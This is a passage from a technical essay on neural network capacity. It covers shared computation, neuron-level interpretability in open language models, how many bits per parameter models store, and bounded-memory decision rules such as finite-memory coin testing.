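Under squared error, an error of 1 adds as much to the loss as a hundred errors of 0.1, so abandoning a function can give a lower loss than making many small errors. Under the fourth power, it adds as much as ten thousand of them. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tried exponents from 2.5 to 8, and all of them led to the shared solution. The distortion measure again determines whether the small system computes some functions accurately and abandons the others, or gets all of them slightly wrong. Squared error was enough to produce sharing in the toy model, which only stored features, but at least for this task, the network needed a loss that penalizes large errors more heavily before it shared computation.

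They then found that the network gives each function a codeword, a set of 5 to 7 neurons that the function's input switches on. Each neuron belongs to 10 to 12 codewords. The input weights cluster around 0.34 for neurons in the codeword and around −0.02 for the rest, and the output weights approximately reverse this coding. Because active functions leak into inactive ones, the network also scales down its outputs to about 81 percent of their correct values.

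Two tests support this account. In the first, the researchers moved the activations that one input produced to the neurons in another input's codeword. For every pair they tried, the strongest output then belonged to the second input's function. In the second test, they rebuilt the whole network from the codewords and three numbers: one input weight for neurons in a codeword, one for neurons outside it, and a scale for the output weights. The rebuilt network's loss was 1.13 times the original's, compared with 28 times for the obvious solution. Hand-designed codewords with little overlap worked as well as the trained ones.

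This is good evidence that training can produce shared computation, in much the way Hänni and colleagues suggested with their random codes, but it covers only one layer and one very regular task. A version with 1,000 functions and 500 neurons also spread its errors fairly evenly, but Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim did not check whether it used the same code. Language models train on a different loss, the negative logarithm of the probability they give to the correct next token, so the toy results don't show which solution these models adopt.

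### Small circuits in a large model

In each transformer layer, a block of neurons called an MLP reads the residual stream and adds its output back to it. In Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, the stream has 4,096 dimensions, and each of the 32 layers has 14,336 MLP neurons. Many neurons in language models respond to inputs that seem unrelated, so researchers mostly turned to sparse autoencoders to find units that are easier to interpret. Several studies in 2026 suggest that researchers gave up on neurons too early.

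In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for the smallest set of units in Llama that could carry out a task. One task was to choose a verb that agrees with its subject, as in "The secretaries near the cars have". They replaced the activation of every unit outside the set with its average and checked whether the model still preferred the right verb. Then they replaced the activations inside the set instead and checked whether the preference disappeared. About 200 neurons were enough to pass both tests almost perfectly, which is roughly the number of units needed with a sparse autoencoder.

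Earlier comparisons had favoured autoencoders partly because they measured the MLP's output in the wrong place, after it had been converted into coordinates of the residual stream. The circuit needed about a hundred times as many units there. A neuron applies a nonlinear function to its own activation, which encourages features to line up with individual neurons. Nothing similar favours the coordinates of the residual stream, so a feature there may lie along any direction. Perpendicular features on rotated axes would therefore give the same result as superposition.

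In a second task, the model had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. Arora and colleagues picked out 23 neurons with clear descriptions and sorted them into groups such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capitals of other states. When they changed a single neuron in the "say a capital" group, the model's top answer to most of 50 similar questions became the state instead of its capital.

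These circuits are easier to work with than most researchers expected, but they are not evidence against shared computation, because many other tasks could use the same neurons. In the network with 50 neurons, each function also used only a few neurons, yet every neuron served at least ten functions.

### One main job per neuron

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, examined neurons in Qwen3-32B, an open language model, and treated each neuron's positive and negative activations as two separate "poles". By a preliminary estimate, roughly 90 percent of poles have one main job, about 7 percent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent remain unexplained.

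The estimate depends on what counts as one job and on how weak an activation one includes. A neuron that responds strongly to the Titanic also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Cammarata attributes most apparent mixtures to how a neuron develops during training. For example, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think it had two unrelated jobs.

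Cammarata also disputes the original evidence for superposition, which came from the image classifier InceptionV1. Cammarata and Chris Olah had found a circuit in which a car feature seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons, and they interpreted this as the network storing the feature for later layers to read. Cammarata now reports that no later layer reads it. After improvements to the architecture, with no change in size or training data, 99 to 100 percent of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret.

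Cammarata then trained versions of this network over a 300-fold range of sizes, which tests a capacity limit directly. Neurons in the smaller networks covered broader concepts, not mixtures of unrelated ones. For example, a smaller network had one neuron for cars where a larger one had several for different kinds of car. If this holds generally, a small network merges similar features that a large network keeps separate. AlexNet, an older image classifier, is a counterexample to the wider claim that neurons are the best units. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* reports that principal components, the perpendicular directions along which activations vary most, explained AlexNet better than its neurons did. That isn't evidence of superposition either, because these directions don't overlap.

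*Media Monitor* (2026) summarises a report in MIT Technology Review that includes two responses to the essay. Chris Potts of Stanford University considered it little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01 percent of how the best models work.

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a technical companion to the essay, tests part of the claim on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. In this mixture-of-experts model, neurons form many groups, and a router selects a few groups for each token. Switching off the weakest 92.2 percent of activations in the selected groups raised the loss by only 2.9 percent. Most neurons had a single function or one that far outweighed the others, but some were polysemantic, with several unrelated functions.

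A rise of 2.9 percent is small for the model as a whole, but the weak activations could still include many features that each matter on only a few tokens. In Vakalis's experiment, a network left out an entire variable that would have lowered its loss by only about a third of a percent.

inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, applied the same limit of 2.9 percent to 23 open models. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons on each token but a larger number. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9 to 21.5 percent between the smallest and largest models, while the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. inneratom-ai also tested whether the neurons owe some of their selectivity to the router. In two mixture-of-experts models, sorting the tokens with a simple clustering method made the neurons look almost as selective, so much of the apparent cleanness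 there came from the sorting. The test didn't include the model that Tigges and colleagues used.

### What a neuron adds to the stream

Most of the older evidence concerned what makes a neuron fire. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, examined what a neuron contributes when it fires. A companion post, *Part 2*, explains that an active neuron adds one fixed vector, multiplied by the neuron's activation, to the residual stream. Shone and Dunlap interpreted these vectors with the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which identifies the concepts an intermediate layer represents. It estimates how small changes at that layer affect later computation and averages the estimates over many positions in text.

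One neuron in a version of Llama 3.1 8B adds "John" to the residual stream both for a question about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for a question about the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron has two unrelated jobs if we classify it by what activates it, but only one if we classify it by what it adds. In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1 percent of the time or less.

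This is the most direct evidence against the kind of sharing in the 50-neuron network. When a neuron fires there, it raises the output of every function whose codeword contains it, 10 to 12 unrelated functions in all. If language models computed mainly in that way, neurons that add several unrelated concepts at once should be common. The J-lens could still miss small contributions, and Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, note that some text positions add a lot of noise to its average.

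### Where superposition could remain

Defenders of superposition can accept nearly all of this, because most of it is about neurons and superposition is about directions. Lawrence Chan's *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* had already distinguished superposition from polysemanticity and described ways neurons can respond to unrelated things without superposition. Evidence that neurons mostly respond to one kind of thing therefore removes one reason to believe in superposition but doesn't show that it is absent.

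If each neuron represents one concept, superposition may be necessary elsewhere in the network. Llama 3.1 8B has about 459,000 MLP neurons, and each adds its own output vector to a residual stream with 4,096 dimensions. With 112 neurons per dimension, most of these vectors must overlap with others. If each neuron contributes a distinct concept that later layers can read, the residual stream holds far more features than it has dimensions. The 2026 studies would then limit where superposition occurs. The neurons would compute separate things, and the residual stream would carry their results in superposition.

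But overlapping vectors are not enough for superposition, because the features must also be recoverable. The Gemma 3 figures suggest that recovering them would be difficult. The largest model has 62 layers, so 286,000 active neurons per token is about 4,600 per layer, all adding to a stream of 5,376 dimensions. Even sparse decoding would need roughly 7,000 dimensions here, before any constant factor, since recovering k active features out of n takes a width of order k log(n/k). Later layers probably read combinations of many neurons' contributions rather than each contribution separately.

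Shone and Dunlap's results on facts fit this. To make a model get a fact wrong, they usually had to change many neurons, and those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact. Arora and colleagues' circuit for Dallas is similar. Its "Dallas" group contains one neuron that responds to various places in Texas and another that responds mainly to Houston, and both presumably also help when the question is about Houston. A network like this can distinguish more cities than it has neurons for cities, even though someone could describe what each neuron does. It would share neurons, as the theory of computation in superposition predicts, but mainly among related functions.

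## Which facts a language model stores, and how it errs on the rest

A network can share neurons among cities in Texas because those cities have a lot in common. But one stranger's birthday doesn't help predict another's, so the network has to store each birthday separately. We can therefore count the bits in such facts and compare the total with the number of bits the weights can hold.

### Bits per parameter

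In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) trained language models on biographies of invented people, with nearly every detail chosen at random. A date of birth with 67,200 equally likely values contains log₂ 67,200 ≈ 16 bits, and a university chosen from 300 contains 8.2 bits. A whole biography contains about 48 bits, plus several more for the name.

Each model's performance sets a lower limit on how many bits it stored. By this measure, models trained on every fact 1,000 times stored about 2 bits per parameter (one adjustable number, such as a weight), regardless of depth and width. At that rate, 100 million parameters hold about 3.7 million biographies. Models trained on each fact only 100 times stored about 1 bit per parameter. Rounding the weights to 8 bits each did not reduce storage, but rounding them to 4 bits reduced it to 0.7 bits per parameter.

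*How much can language models memorize?*, a 2026 paper by Morris and colleagues, gives a higher figure of about 3.6 bits per parameter. It comes from models trained on random sequences, which contain no pattern to learn, so whatever a model retains about them is memorisation.

*How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues, 2026) looked for the smallest one-layer transformer that could recall every fact in a list. Each fact had the form (Paris, capital of, France), with the last part chosen at random. The width needed grew only with the logarithm of the number of facts, and a width of 19 was enough for 49,920 facts.

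This does not get around the limit on bits, because the network also stores one vector for every entity. In the largest network, these vectors made up 99 percent of the parameters. Counting all parameters, Basareh and colleagues found 2.04 to 2.19 bits per parameter for every list of 1,560 facts or more. Width alone can also mislead in the other direction. For 9,216 facts, the network needed a width of 6 when there were 9,216 entities and one relation, but 45 when there were 96 of each. By their figures, the two networks stored about 2.2 and 1.8 bits per parameter.

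Other set-ups give different capacities per parameter. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports 0.78 bits per parameter for transformers that memorised random labels. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) measures adapters, which are small sets of extra weights trained while the original model stays fixed. An adapter on a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters stored at least 2.00 bits per adapter parameter. The method counts a random sequence only if the adapter can encode it in fewer than 704 bits, so some adapters scored zero although they had learned the general statistics of the data.

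### Facts in competition with web text

How much a network stores about one set of facts also depends on the rest of its training data. When Allen-Zhu and Li added seven parts of junk text to one part of useful text, storage of the useful facts fell 20-fold at 100 exposures but only 1.3-fold at 1,000. Marking the useful text with a special token, much as a domain name marks a Wikipedia page, reduced the 20-fold loss to twofold.

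Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, found sharper effects. They trained Pythia models, a family of open language models, on a mixture of invented biographies and ordinary web text. A model with 70 million parameters and 320,000 people to learn had near-zero recall when biographies made up 25 percent or less of the mixture, and its recall began to improve steadily only above 30 percent. A model with 410 million parameters and 1.28 million people to learn recalled almost nothing when the mixture was 30 percent biographies, but its recall was about 80 percent when the mixture was 40 percent biographies.

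Below the threshold, repetition hardly helped. At a ratio of 0.2, Gu and colleagues trained the smaller model on each biography about 3,000 times, and recall was still near zero. The model had enough capacity to store them all. If a biography contains about 50 bits, 320,000 of them contain 16 million bits, while 70 million parameters at 2 bits each can hold 140 million.

Their explanation is that the model lowered its loss more by using its bits for web text. They treat a fully trained model as an optimal bounded-capacity learner, which reaches the lowest loss possible with a fixed number of bits about the world. Such a learner follows the marginal-value rule, using its next bit wherever it lowers the total loss most.

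As a network stores more about web text, each additional bit lowers the loss by less, because the first bits capture common patterns and later ones capture rarer patterns. With the biographies, each bit lowers the loss by the same amount until the network has stored them all, because everyone in the data is equally common.

To see why this produces a jump, suppose that capacity comes in blocks and, with invented numbers, that five successive blocks of web text lower the loss by 40, 20, 13, 10 and 8 points. Storing all the biographies takes exactly one block and lowers the loss by 9. A network with four blocks uses them all for web text and learns no biographies, while a network with five uses one to learn all the biographies, because 9 is more than 8. Raising the mixing ratio has a similar effect. If storing the biographies now lowers the loss by 11 points, the network with four blocks learns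 all of them in place of its fourth block of web text.

With smoothly diminishing returns, the change is steep but not instantaneous. Once a growing network reaches the threshold, all its extra capacity goes to the biographies until it has stored every one. Storing 16 million bits of biographies takes only 8 million more parameters.

The theory also predicts how common a fact must be. Suppose the loss on web text falls with capacity M as M^(−α). The value of one more bit of web text then falls as M^(−α−1), so a network learns a fact only if its frequency in the training data exceeds a threshold proportional to

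1 / M^(α+1).

Gu and colleagues tested this with 10,000 invented people, some much more common in the training data than others. They predicted an exponent of 1.28 from the loss on web text and measured 1.15 from the thresholds. Doubling a network's size therefore lowered the minimum frequency at which it learned a fact by 55 percent, close to the predicted 59 percent. They found a similar power law for real facts in three families of open models, using Wikipedia page views as a proxy for frequency, although the exponent differed between families.

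A network can therefore learn more facts from a smaller set. When Gu and colleagues kept a random half of the biographies and showed those more often, the 410-million-parameter model's recall rose from near zero to 37 percent. Recall was 40 percent when they kept 56 percent of the biographies, but when they kept 62.5 percent, each biography appeared too rarely and recall collapsed again.

In *Cram Less to Fit More*, Ye, Feldman and Talwar (2026) found that training does not reach the best allocation when the facts contain more information than the network can hold. Recall then falls short of the capacity limit, and the shortfall is worse when some facts are much more frequent than others. For overloaded networks, this is direct evidence against the assumption made above that training comes near the best solution that fits. The paper proposes limiting the number of facts by using the training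 loss to select data.

### Why a full memory accepts falsehoods

A network with incomplete information about its facts still has to answer questions about them. Guo and Li (2026), in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, study a network that gives every claim a score between 0 and 1 for how likely it is to be true. The facts are a random selection from a far larger set of plausible claims, and the rest are false. They prove that, as facts become a vanishing share of the claims, the memory needed per fact is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between P, the distribution of scores on facts, and Q, the distribution of scores on falsehoods, where P and Q are the pair with the smallest divergence that keeps errors within set limits.

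The simplest case is a filter, which only accepts or rejects. Suppose it must accept every fact but may also accept one falsehood in 16. A fact always scores 1 and a falsehood scores 1 with probability 1/16, so the divergence is log₂ 16 = 4 bits per fact. Each further bit halves the share of falsehoods it accepts.

We can see where the 4 bits come from by imagining a long list of random rules, each of which accepts one claim in 16. A given rule accepts all n facts with probability 1/16ⁿ, so finding one that does means checking about 16ⁿ rules. Recording its place in the list takes log₂ 16ⁿ = 4n bits, or 4 per fact. The rule also accepts one in 16 of the other claims.

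Storing facts without error takes much more memory than recognising them while accepting some false ones. One of Guo and Li's experiments used 15,145 random strings of 15 letters as the facts. An exact list of these takes about 58 bits per string, but 4 bits per string are enough to recognise all of them and reject 94 percent of other strings.

A network could instead forget some facts and accept fewer falsehoods. Whether this is better depends on the loss function. Log loss is −ln x for a fact with score x, and −ln(1 − x) for a falsehood with that score. The table compares three ways to use 4 bits per fact. Each uses the best possible scores, and the average loss on facts and the average loss on falsehoods have equal weight.

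| Facts accepted | Falsehoods accepted | Total log loss |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 6.3% | 0.24 |
| 90% | 3.2% | 0.47 |
| 50% | 0.1% | 0.96 |

Forgetting facts adds a lot to the loss because the rejected claims then include some facts. The network cannot give any rejected claim a score of zero, since a fact with a score of zero has infinite loss. If it never rejects a fact, it can give a score of zero to 15 of every 16 falsehoods. It cannot tell the remaining falsehoods from facts, so it gives both the same score, 0.94 in this example.

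Guo and Li proved that this is the only optimal pattern under log loss. A stricter threshold for accepting claims does not help, because any threshold that rejects the remaining falsehoods also rejects every fact. The small memory resembles the full list only in that it includes every fact on it. It merges those facts with unrelated falsehoods that should be rejected.

Guo and Li then trained small transformers to distinguish the 15,145 strings from others. Some false strings did score in the same high range as the true ones. The networks used about 12 percent more information than the theoretical minimum for their losses. The match with the theory was poorer when training gave little weight to the facts, because both sets of scores spread out. With adapters on Qwen3.5-2B, a larger pretrained model, the excess was 14 to 22 percent, both for random 13-digit numbers and for real ISBNs.

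These networks were trained on false claims labelled as false. Ordinary pretraining teaches a model to continue text, not to judge claims, so the theorem applies most directly when someone asks a model whether a claim is true.

### Wrong answers about facts the network has seen

Many questions ask for an answer instead of a judgement. Wang, Xu and Guo (2026), in *The Cost of Compression*, consider N questions, each with K equally likely answers. A network sees the answers to M of them and can store B bits. They proved that its error rate over all the questions is at least

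(M/N) δ(B/M) + (1 − M/N)(1 − 1/K).

The first term covers answers that the network saw but stored imperfectly, and the second covers questions whose answers it never saw, where it can only guess. Here δ(r), which comes from the rate-distortion function, is the lowest possible error rate with r bits per answer.

An answer with ten options takes log₂ 10 ≈ 3.32 bits to store, so 160 bits can hold about 48 such answers without error. The table gives the lowest possible error rates with 160 bits and 5,000 questions.

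| Answers seen | Bits per answer | Error on answers seen | Error on all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 3.20 | 1.1% | 89.1% |
| 500 | 0.32 | 65.3% | 87.5% |
| 2,000 | 0.08 | 78.7% | 85.5% |

As the network sees more answers, its overall error falls slightly, but it becomes much less reliable on any particular answer it has seen. It could store 48 of the 500 answers exactly and guess the rest, but its error on the 500 would then be 81 percent. Given a numbered list of 2¹⁶⁰ random answer sheets, it could reach 65 percent by storing the number of the sheet that matches the most answers. The calculation also favours the network by leaving out the memory needed to record which questions it has seen.

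Guo and Li's network recognises every fact, while the network in this table gets most of its facts wrong. The results are compatible because they measure different errors. Suppose a network has 4 bits for each of many birthdays, but storing one of 365 possible dates takes about 8.5 bits.

| Use of 4 bits per birthday | Correct when asked for the date | Log loss on the date |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow every birthday to about 23 dates | 4% | 4.5 bits |
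| Store 47% of birthdays exactly and forget the rest | 47% | 4.5 bits |
| Best code for exact answers | 58% | 4.5 bits |

The first network accepts every correct birthday, as a filter would, but it also accepts about 22 other dates, so it rarely picks the right one. The second is a fragmented model. The third gives a definite date for everyone, but the date is often wrong.

Language models minimise log loss on the next token, and the three are equal by that measure, because each stored bit lowers the total loss over all the birthdays by one bit, whichever birthday it concerns. The loss therefore does not determine what the best small memory contains, as in the example of the two fair coin tosses. When some facts are more common than others, a bit about a more common fact lowers the loss more, so the best network stores common facts in full and drops the rare ones. This is the threshold that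 Gu and colleagues measured.

Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned several Qwen and DeepSeek models on random facts, each with ten possible answers. As the number of facts grew, the models' error on facts they had seen rose towards 90 percent, the rate for guessing. Larger adapters delayed the rise. The models began to fail on paraphrased questions earlier than on direct ones. The bound doesn't explain this difference, since a stored answer should work for any wording. The models therefore had some trouble retrieving facts as well as storing them.

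### Rules and facts in one budget

If Alice's father is Bob and Bob's mother is Carol, then Carol is Alice's grandmother. A network that has learned that a father's mother is a grandmother does not have to store the third fact. Wang and colleagues calculate the benefit for a network with 160 bits of storage and 250 basic facts, each of which determines the answers to ten questions. The best network answers 47 percent of those 2,500 questions correctly, compared with 21 percent of 2,000 questions whose answers are unrelated.

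That calculation does not charge the network for storing the rules. Xu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Rules, Memorizing Facts*, include that cost. They split the information that a trained network W holds about its training data S into three parts:

I(W;S) = I(W;Θ) + I(W;B|Θ) + I(W;K|Z).

The first part concerns the rules, Θ, and the second concerns the atomic facts, B, which no rule implies. The third records which of the true facts, Z, happened to be in the training data as examples, K. This record does not help distinguish true from false.

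The three parts share the same storage capacity. Suppose a network has 6,000 bits and must recognise 1,000 atomic facts. If it uses all its capacity for these facts, it has 6 bits per fact and accepts at least one falsehood in 64. If the rules take 2,000 bits, only 4 bits per fact remain, and it accepts at least one in 16. Storing the rules still saves space if they replace derived facts that would take more than 2,000 bits.

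Xu and colleagues tested the competition on small transformers that learned family-style relations. They kept the number of training facts fixed and raised the number of rules from 16 to 256 and then 6,400. With more rules, networks of the same size accepted more false atomic claims, though the effect was weaker in larger networks. The measure is sensitive to outliers because its threshold is set low enough to accept every true fact, so a single badly learned fact can cause many false claims to be accepted. The experiment supports the direction of the effect but not the formula, because Xu and colleagues did not measure the three kinds of information directly.

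Basareh and colleagues also tested lists in which one relation followed from two others, and lists in which every relation was symmetric, like "sibling of". From 360 facts upwards, both kinds could be stored in narrower networks than random lists, but only after an extensive search for good training settings. When the researchers adjusted just the learning rate and the batch size, the structured lists needed the same width as the random ones. An ordinary training run might therefore store facts individually even when a rule could supply them.

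Networks may begin to learn rules because their memory is full. Morris and colleagues report that models memorise their training data until they reach capacity, then memorise less about particular examples and begin to generalise. But learning a rule also takes capacity. Gu and colleagues found the same kind of threshold when they mixed web text with worked examples of calculating the slope of a line. Small models, or models that saw too few examples, did not learn the method.

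### Facts about the real world

Real facts are not random, and some are more common than others. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) tested 93 open models, with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, on 1,400 questions at seven levels of obscurity. The hardest questions included ones about the research fields of little-cited computer scientists. Accuracy rose by roughly the same amount with each tenfold increase in model size, and larger models correctly answered questions about more obscure facts. We would expect this if the frequency threshold for storing a fact fell with model size.

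Newer models did no better on factual questions than older models of the same size, whereas the size needed for a given score on reasoning tests has halved about every three and a half months. In mixture-of-experts models, the total number of parameters predicted accuracy better than the number used for each token. Similarly, Allen-Zhu and Li had found that a model with 32 experts stored only 1.3 times less than a dense model of the same total size, even though it used just 8.8 percent of its parameters at a time.

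Part of the trend with size comes from how Li chose the questions. Li removed any question that a stronger reference model got wrong and a weaker one got right, which favours questions that larger models answer better. Accuracy also counts facts rather than the bits needed to store them. A founding year may have about 500 plausible values and so take about 9 bits to store, but a model that knows when most universities in a country opened needs fewer. Such regularities do not always help. Real ISBNs share publisher prefixes, but Guo and Li gave the false ones realistic prefixes too, so a network could not use prefixes to tell true ISBNs from false ones.

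A more serious difficulty is that nobody can observe how many bits a model devotes to a particular set of facts. Researchers infer the number from the model's errors, so they cannot then use it to explain those errors. The parameter count is a poor substitute. Guo and Li's adapters stored only 0.17 to 0.27 bits of information about the facts per trainable parameter, around a tenth of the usual 2 bits. If the usual figure implied 10 bits per fact for some model, then under the theory it could recognise every fact while accepting only one falsehood in 1,024. With a tenth of that memory, or 1 bit per fact, it would have to accept one in two.

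## Whether the best bounded solution resembles the ideal one

The argument from ideal systems to trained networks assumes that the best solution within a network's capacity is part of the ideal solution or a coarse version of it, as when a network stores half of the birthdays or a rough version of each. This assumption partly fails even for the simple problem of telling two coins apart, where the best small memory follows a rule that an ideal reasoner would never use.

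### The best program a machine can run

Bounded optimality means being the best program that a given machine can run in a given environment. Russell and Subramanian (1995), in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, write it as

l_opt = argmax V(l, M, E), over all programs l that the machine M can run,

where V is the expected utility of running l on M in the environments E. Perfect rationality instead maximises over every possible way of turning observations into actions, including ways that no program could carry out in time. A computer with 8 megabytes of program memory can hold 2 to the power of 67 million different programs. At least one of them must have the best expected score at tournament chess, although nobody knows which.

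This differs from computing the ideal answer slowly. A chess program that searches every line of play to the end would eventually find the right move, but Russell and Subramanian remark that it might take 10⁵⁰ times too long. Cutting the ideal computation short doesn't necessarily help either. In one of their examples, an agent can choose among three procedures, which give no answer until they finish:

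| Running time | Quality of the answer | Expected quality if the deadline is equally likely at any moment in 10 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 0.2 | 0.16 |
| 5 seconds | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 7 seconds | 0.7 | 0.21 |

With a fixed deadline of six seconds, the best program runs the five-second procedure, because the seven-second one would not finish in time. Russell and Subramanian suspected, without proving it, that programs designed to reach the ideal answer eventually are poor starting points for finding bounded-optimal ones.

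### Resource-rational analysis

Psychologists have applied the same idea to people. In resource-rational analysis, as Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, define it, the best heuristic for a decision is the one that maximises

E[utility of the result] − E[cost of the time and mental resources used],

among the heuristics that a human brain can execute. An analysis has five steps:

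1. Describe the problem that some part of the mind solves, and its ideal solution.
2. Propose a set of algorithms the mind could use, with the cost of running them and the benefit of greater accuracy.
3. Find the algorithm in this set with the best balance of accuracy and cost.
4. Compare its predictions with what people do.
5. Revise the assumptions about the problem or the mind where the predictions fail, then repeat or stop.

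The first step uses the ideal solution to define the problem, but the third step does not favor algorithms that work the same way. Suppose someone who wants to win at least $5 must choose among seven gambles. If every payoff of the second gamble is above $5, they may take it without looking at the other five. This can be the best policy when looking takes effort, even though the person never estimates, even roughly, what the skipped gambles are worth.

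The bounded solution sometimes stays close to the ideal. When people judge whether more dots are moving left or right, the best way to trade speed for accuracy is to add up the evidence for each side and stop when the difference reaches a threshold. An observer with unlimited time would add up the evidence the same way, but for longer.

### Two coins and four memory states

Suppose a coin lands heads either 60 or 40 percent of the time, with equal prior probability. A machine receives an endless series of tosses and keeps a running guess about which bias the coin has. It has m memory states, and its next state can depend only on its current state and the latest toss.

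An ideal observer needs to track only the number of heads minus the number of tails, because each head multiplies the odds in favour of the 60 percent coin by 1.5 and each tail divides them by 1.5. The observer eventually becomes almost certain of the answer, which takes one bit to store, so two memory states might seem to be enough.

They are not. Hellman and Cover (1970), in *Learning with Finite Memory*, worked out the lowest long-run error that any such machine can approach. For equal priors, as Hellman (1972), in *The Effects of Randomization on Finite-Memory Decision Schemes*, writes it, the error is

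1 / (γ^((m−1)/2) + 1).

Here γ is the highest likelihood ratio a single toss can give, divided by the lowest. A head has a ratio of 1.5 and a tail 1/1.5, so γ is 2.25. The limit is 40 percent with two states and 23 percent with four, because the memory can hold the answer but not all the evidence needed to reach it.

The obvious way to shrink the ideal observer to four states is a counter. It moves up one state after a head and down one after a tail, stays put when it cannot go further, and guesses the 60 percent coin in states 3 and 4. By Hellman's formula for counters, its error is 31 percent. The near-optimal rule uses the same four states and the same moves, except at the ends. It ignores most tails in state 4 and most heads in state 1, choosing at random which ones to act on.

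The next table gives the errors of several four-state memories. The counters start in one of the two middle states.

| Four-state memory | Error after 50 tosses | Long-run error |
|---|---|---|
| Store two tosses exactly | 40% | 40% |
| Counter that never leaves an end state | 37% | 37% |
| Counter that leaves after every contrary toss | 31% | 31% |
| Counter that leaves after 1 contrary toss in 10 | 26% | 24% |
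| Counter that leaves after 1 contrary toss in 100 | 35% | 23% |

To see why reluctance helps, suppose the coin is the 60 percent one. To leave the wrong end, the counter needs a head, which comes up 60 percent of the time, and it then reaches the correct end before falling back with probability 9/19. To leave the correct end, it needs a tail, which comes up 40 percent of the time, and it then crosses over with probability 4/19. Crossings from the wrong end are therefore 3.375 times as likely as crossings from the correct one, so a counter that spends nearly all its time at the ends is at the correct end about 77 percent of the time. A counter that leaves readily spends much more time in the middle, where its guesses are right only 60 percent of the time.

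The less often the machine leaves a conclusion, the lower its long-run error, but if it never leaves, it is stuck with its first conclusion and its error jumps to 37 percent. This is why, as Hellman and Cover found, there is generally no best rule, though rules can come arbitrarily close to the limit.

The machine's memory states still resemble the ideal ones. State 3 corresponds to a 60 percent belief in the 60 percent coin, which an ideal observer would hold after seeing one more head than tails. State 4 corresponds to a 77 percent belief, the ideal after three more heads than tails. A researcher who examined only the states would find a coarse belief state, but the update rule differs from the ideal one. A tail always changes an ideal observer's odds by the same factor, whereas in the near-optimal machine it has its full effect in state 3 and almost none in state 4.

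A limit on incoming information does not always distort the update rule in this way. Tanaka and colleagues' best controller had such a limit and still updated its beliefs exactly.

### How much the randomness is worth

A deterministic machine can make up for its lack of randomness with extra memory. Hellman proved that, for any problem, a fixed number of extra bits is enough, however large the memory. One extra bit is enough for these coins. A six-state counter that responds to every toss has an error of 23 percent, the same as the limit for four states.

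Randomization helps much more on other problems. Suppose one coin lands heads 99 percent of the time and the other 40 percent, so a tail is strong evidence for the second coin and a head is weak evidence for the first. A two-state machine that remembers only the latest toss has an error of 20.5 percent. If it instead switches its guess to the 40 percent coin after every tail, but switches back after only a random one in eight heads, its error falls to 7.6 percent. Hellman and Cover (1971), in *On Memory Saved by Randomization*, proved that for any memory size there is a problem on which every deterministic machine of that size does little better than guessing, while a randomized machine with two states has almost no error.

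The two results are compatible because the extra memory in Hellman's theorem depends on the problem. Berg, Ordentlich and Shayevitz, in *Binary Hypothesis Testing with Deterministic Finite-Memory Decision Rules*, showed that the factor by which a deterministic machine must multiply its number of states grows without bound as one coin comes closer to always landing heads.

### Biases that follow from a good rule

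In *Bounded Memory and Biases in Information Processing*, Wilson (2003) argues that rules of this kind could explain several well-known human biases. In the model, a person receives signals about which of two states the world is in. After each signal, there is a small chance that the process ends and the person has to decide. With at least three memory states, the best rule almost never leaves the two end states. The chance of leaving shrinks as the expected number of signals grows, but slowly enough that the person still has a good chance of leaving before deciding.

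Several biases follow, and the 60 and 40 percent coins can illustrate them:

- First impressions count too much. With three memory states, a person who starts in the middle moves to an end after one toss and may stay there for a long time.
- The same evidence can drive people apart. Suppose two people have four memory states each, one starts in state 2 and the other in state 3, and both see a tail and then two heads. The first drops to state 1 and probably stays there, so their belief in the 60 percent coin falls from 40 to 23 percent. The second moves to state 2, then 3, then 4, and their belief rises from 60 to 77 percent. An ideal observer would have raised both beliefs, to 50 and 69 percent.
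- Confidence is too high early and too low later. After a single head, the person with three states has a belief of 69 percent, when 60 would be correct. After 20 more heads than tails, the correct belief is above 99.9 percent, but theirs is still 69.

Wilson compares the second case with a 1979 experiment by Lord, Ross and Lepper, in which supporters and opponents of capital punishment read the same studies and both groups became more confident in their views. The published version, *Bounded Memory and Biases in Information Processing* (2014), extends the analysis to many kinds of signal. Jehiel and Steiner (2021) use a different model, in which people can collect as many signals as they like but remember only a few, and derive both confirmation bias and the overweighting of rare events.

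These models show that a good rule for a small memory can produce such biases, but they don't establish that this is why people have them. Someone with a strong opinion about capital punishment probably has more than four memory states for it.

### When the coin can change

The case for ignoring evidence also depends on the world staying the same. In *Learning in Hidden Markov Models with Bounded Memory*, Monte and Said (2010) studied a world that switches between two states with probability α at each step and produces signals that are each correct with probability γ. They proved that if α is at least γ(1 − γ), a two-state memory that stores the latest signal performs as well as an ideal observer with unlimited memory.

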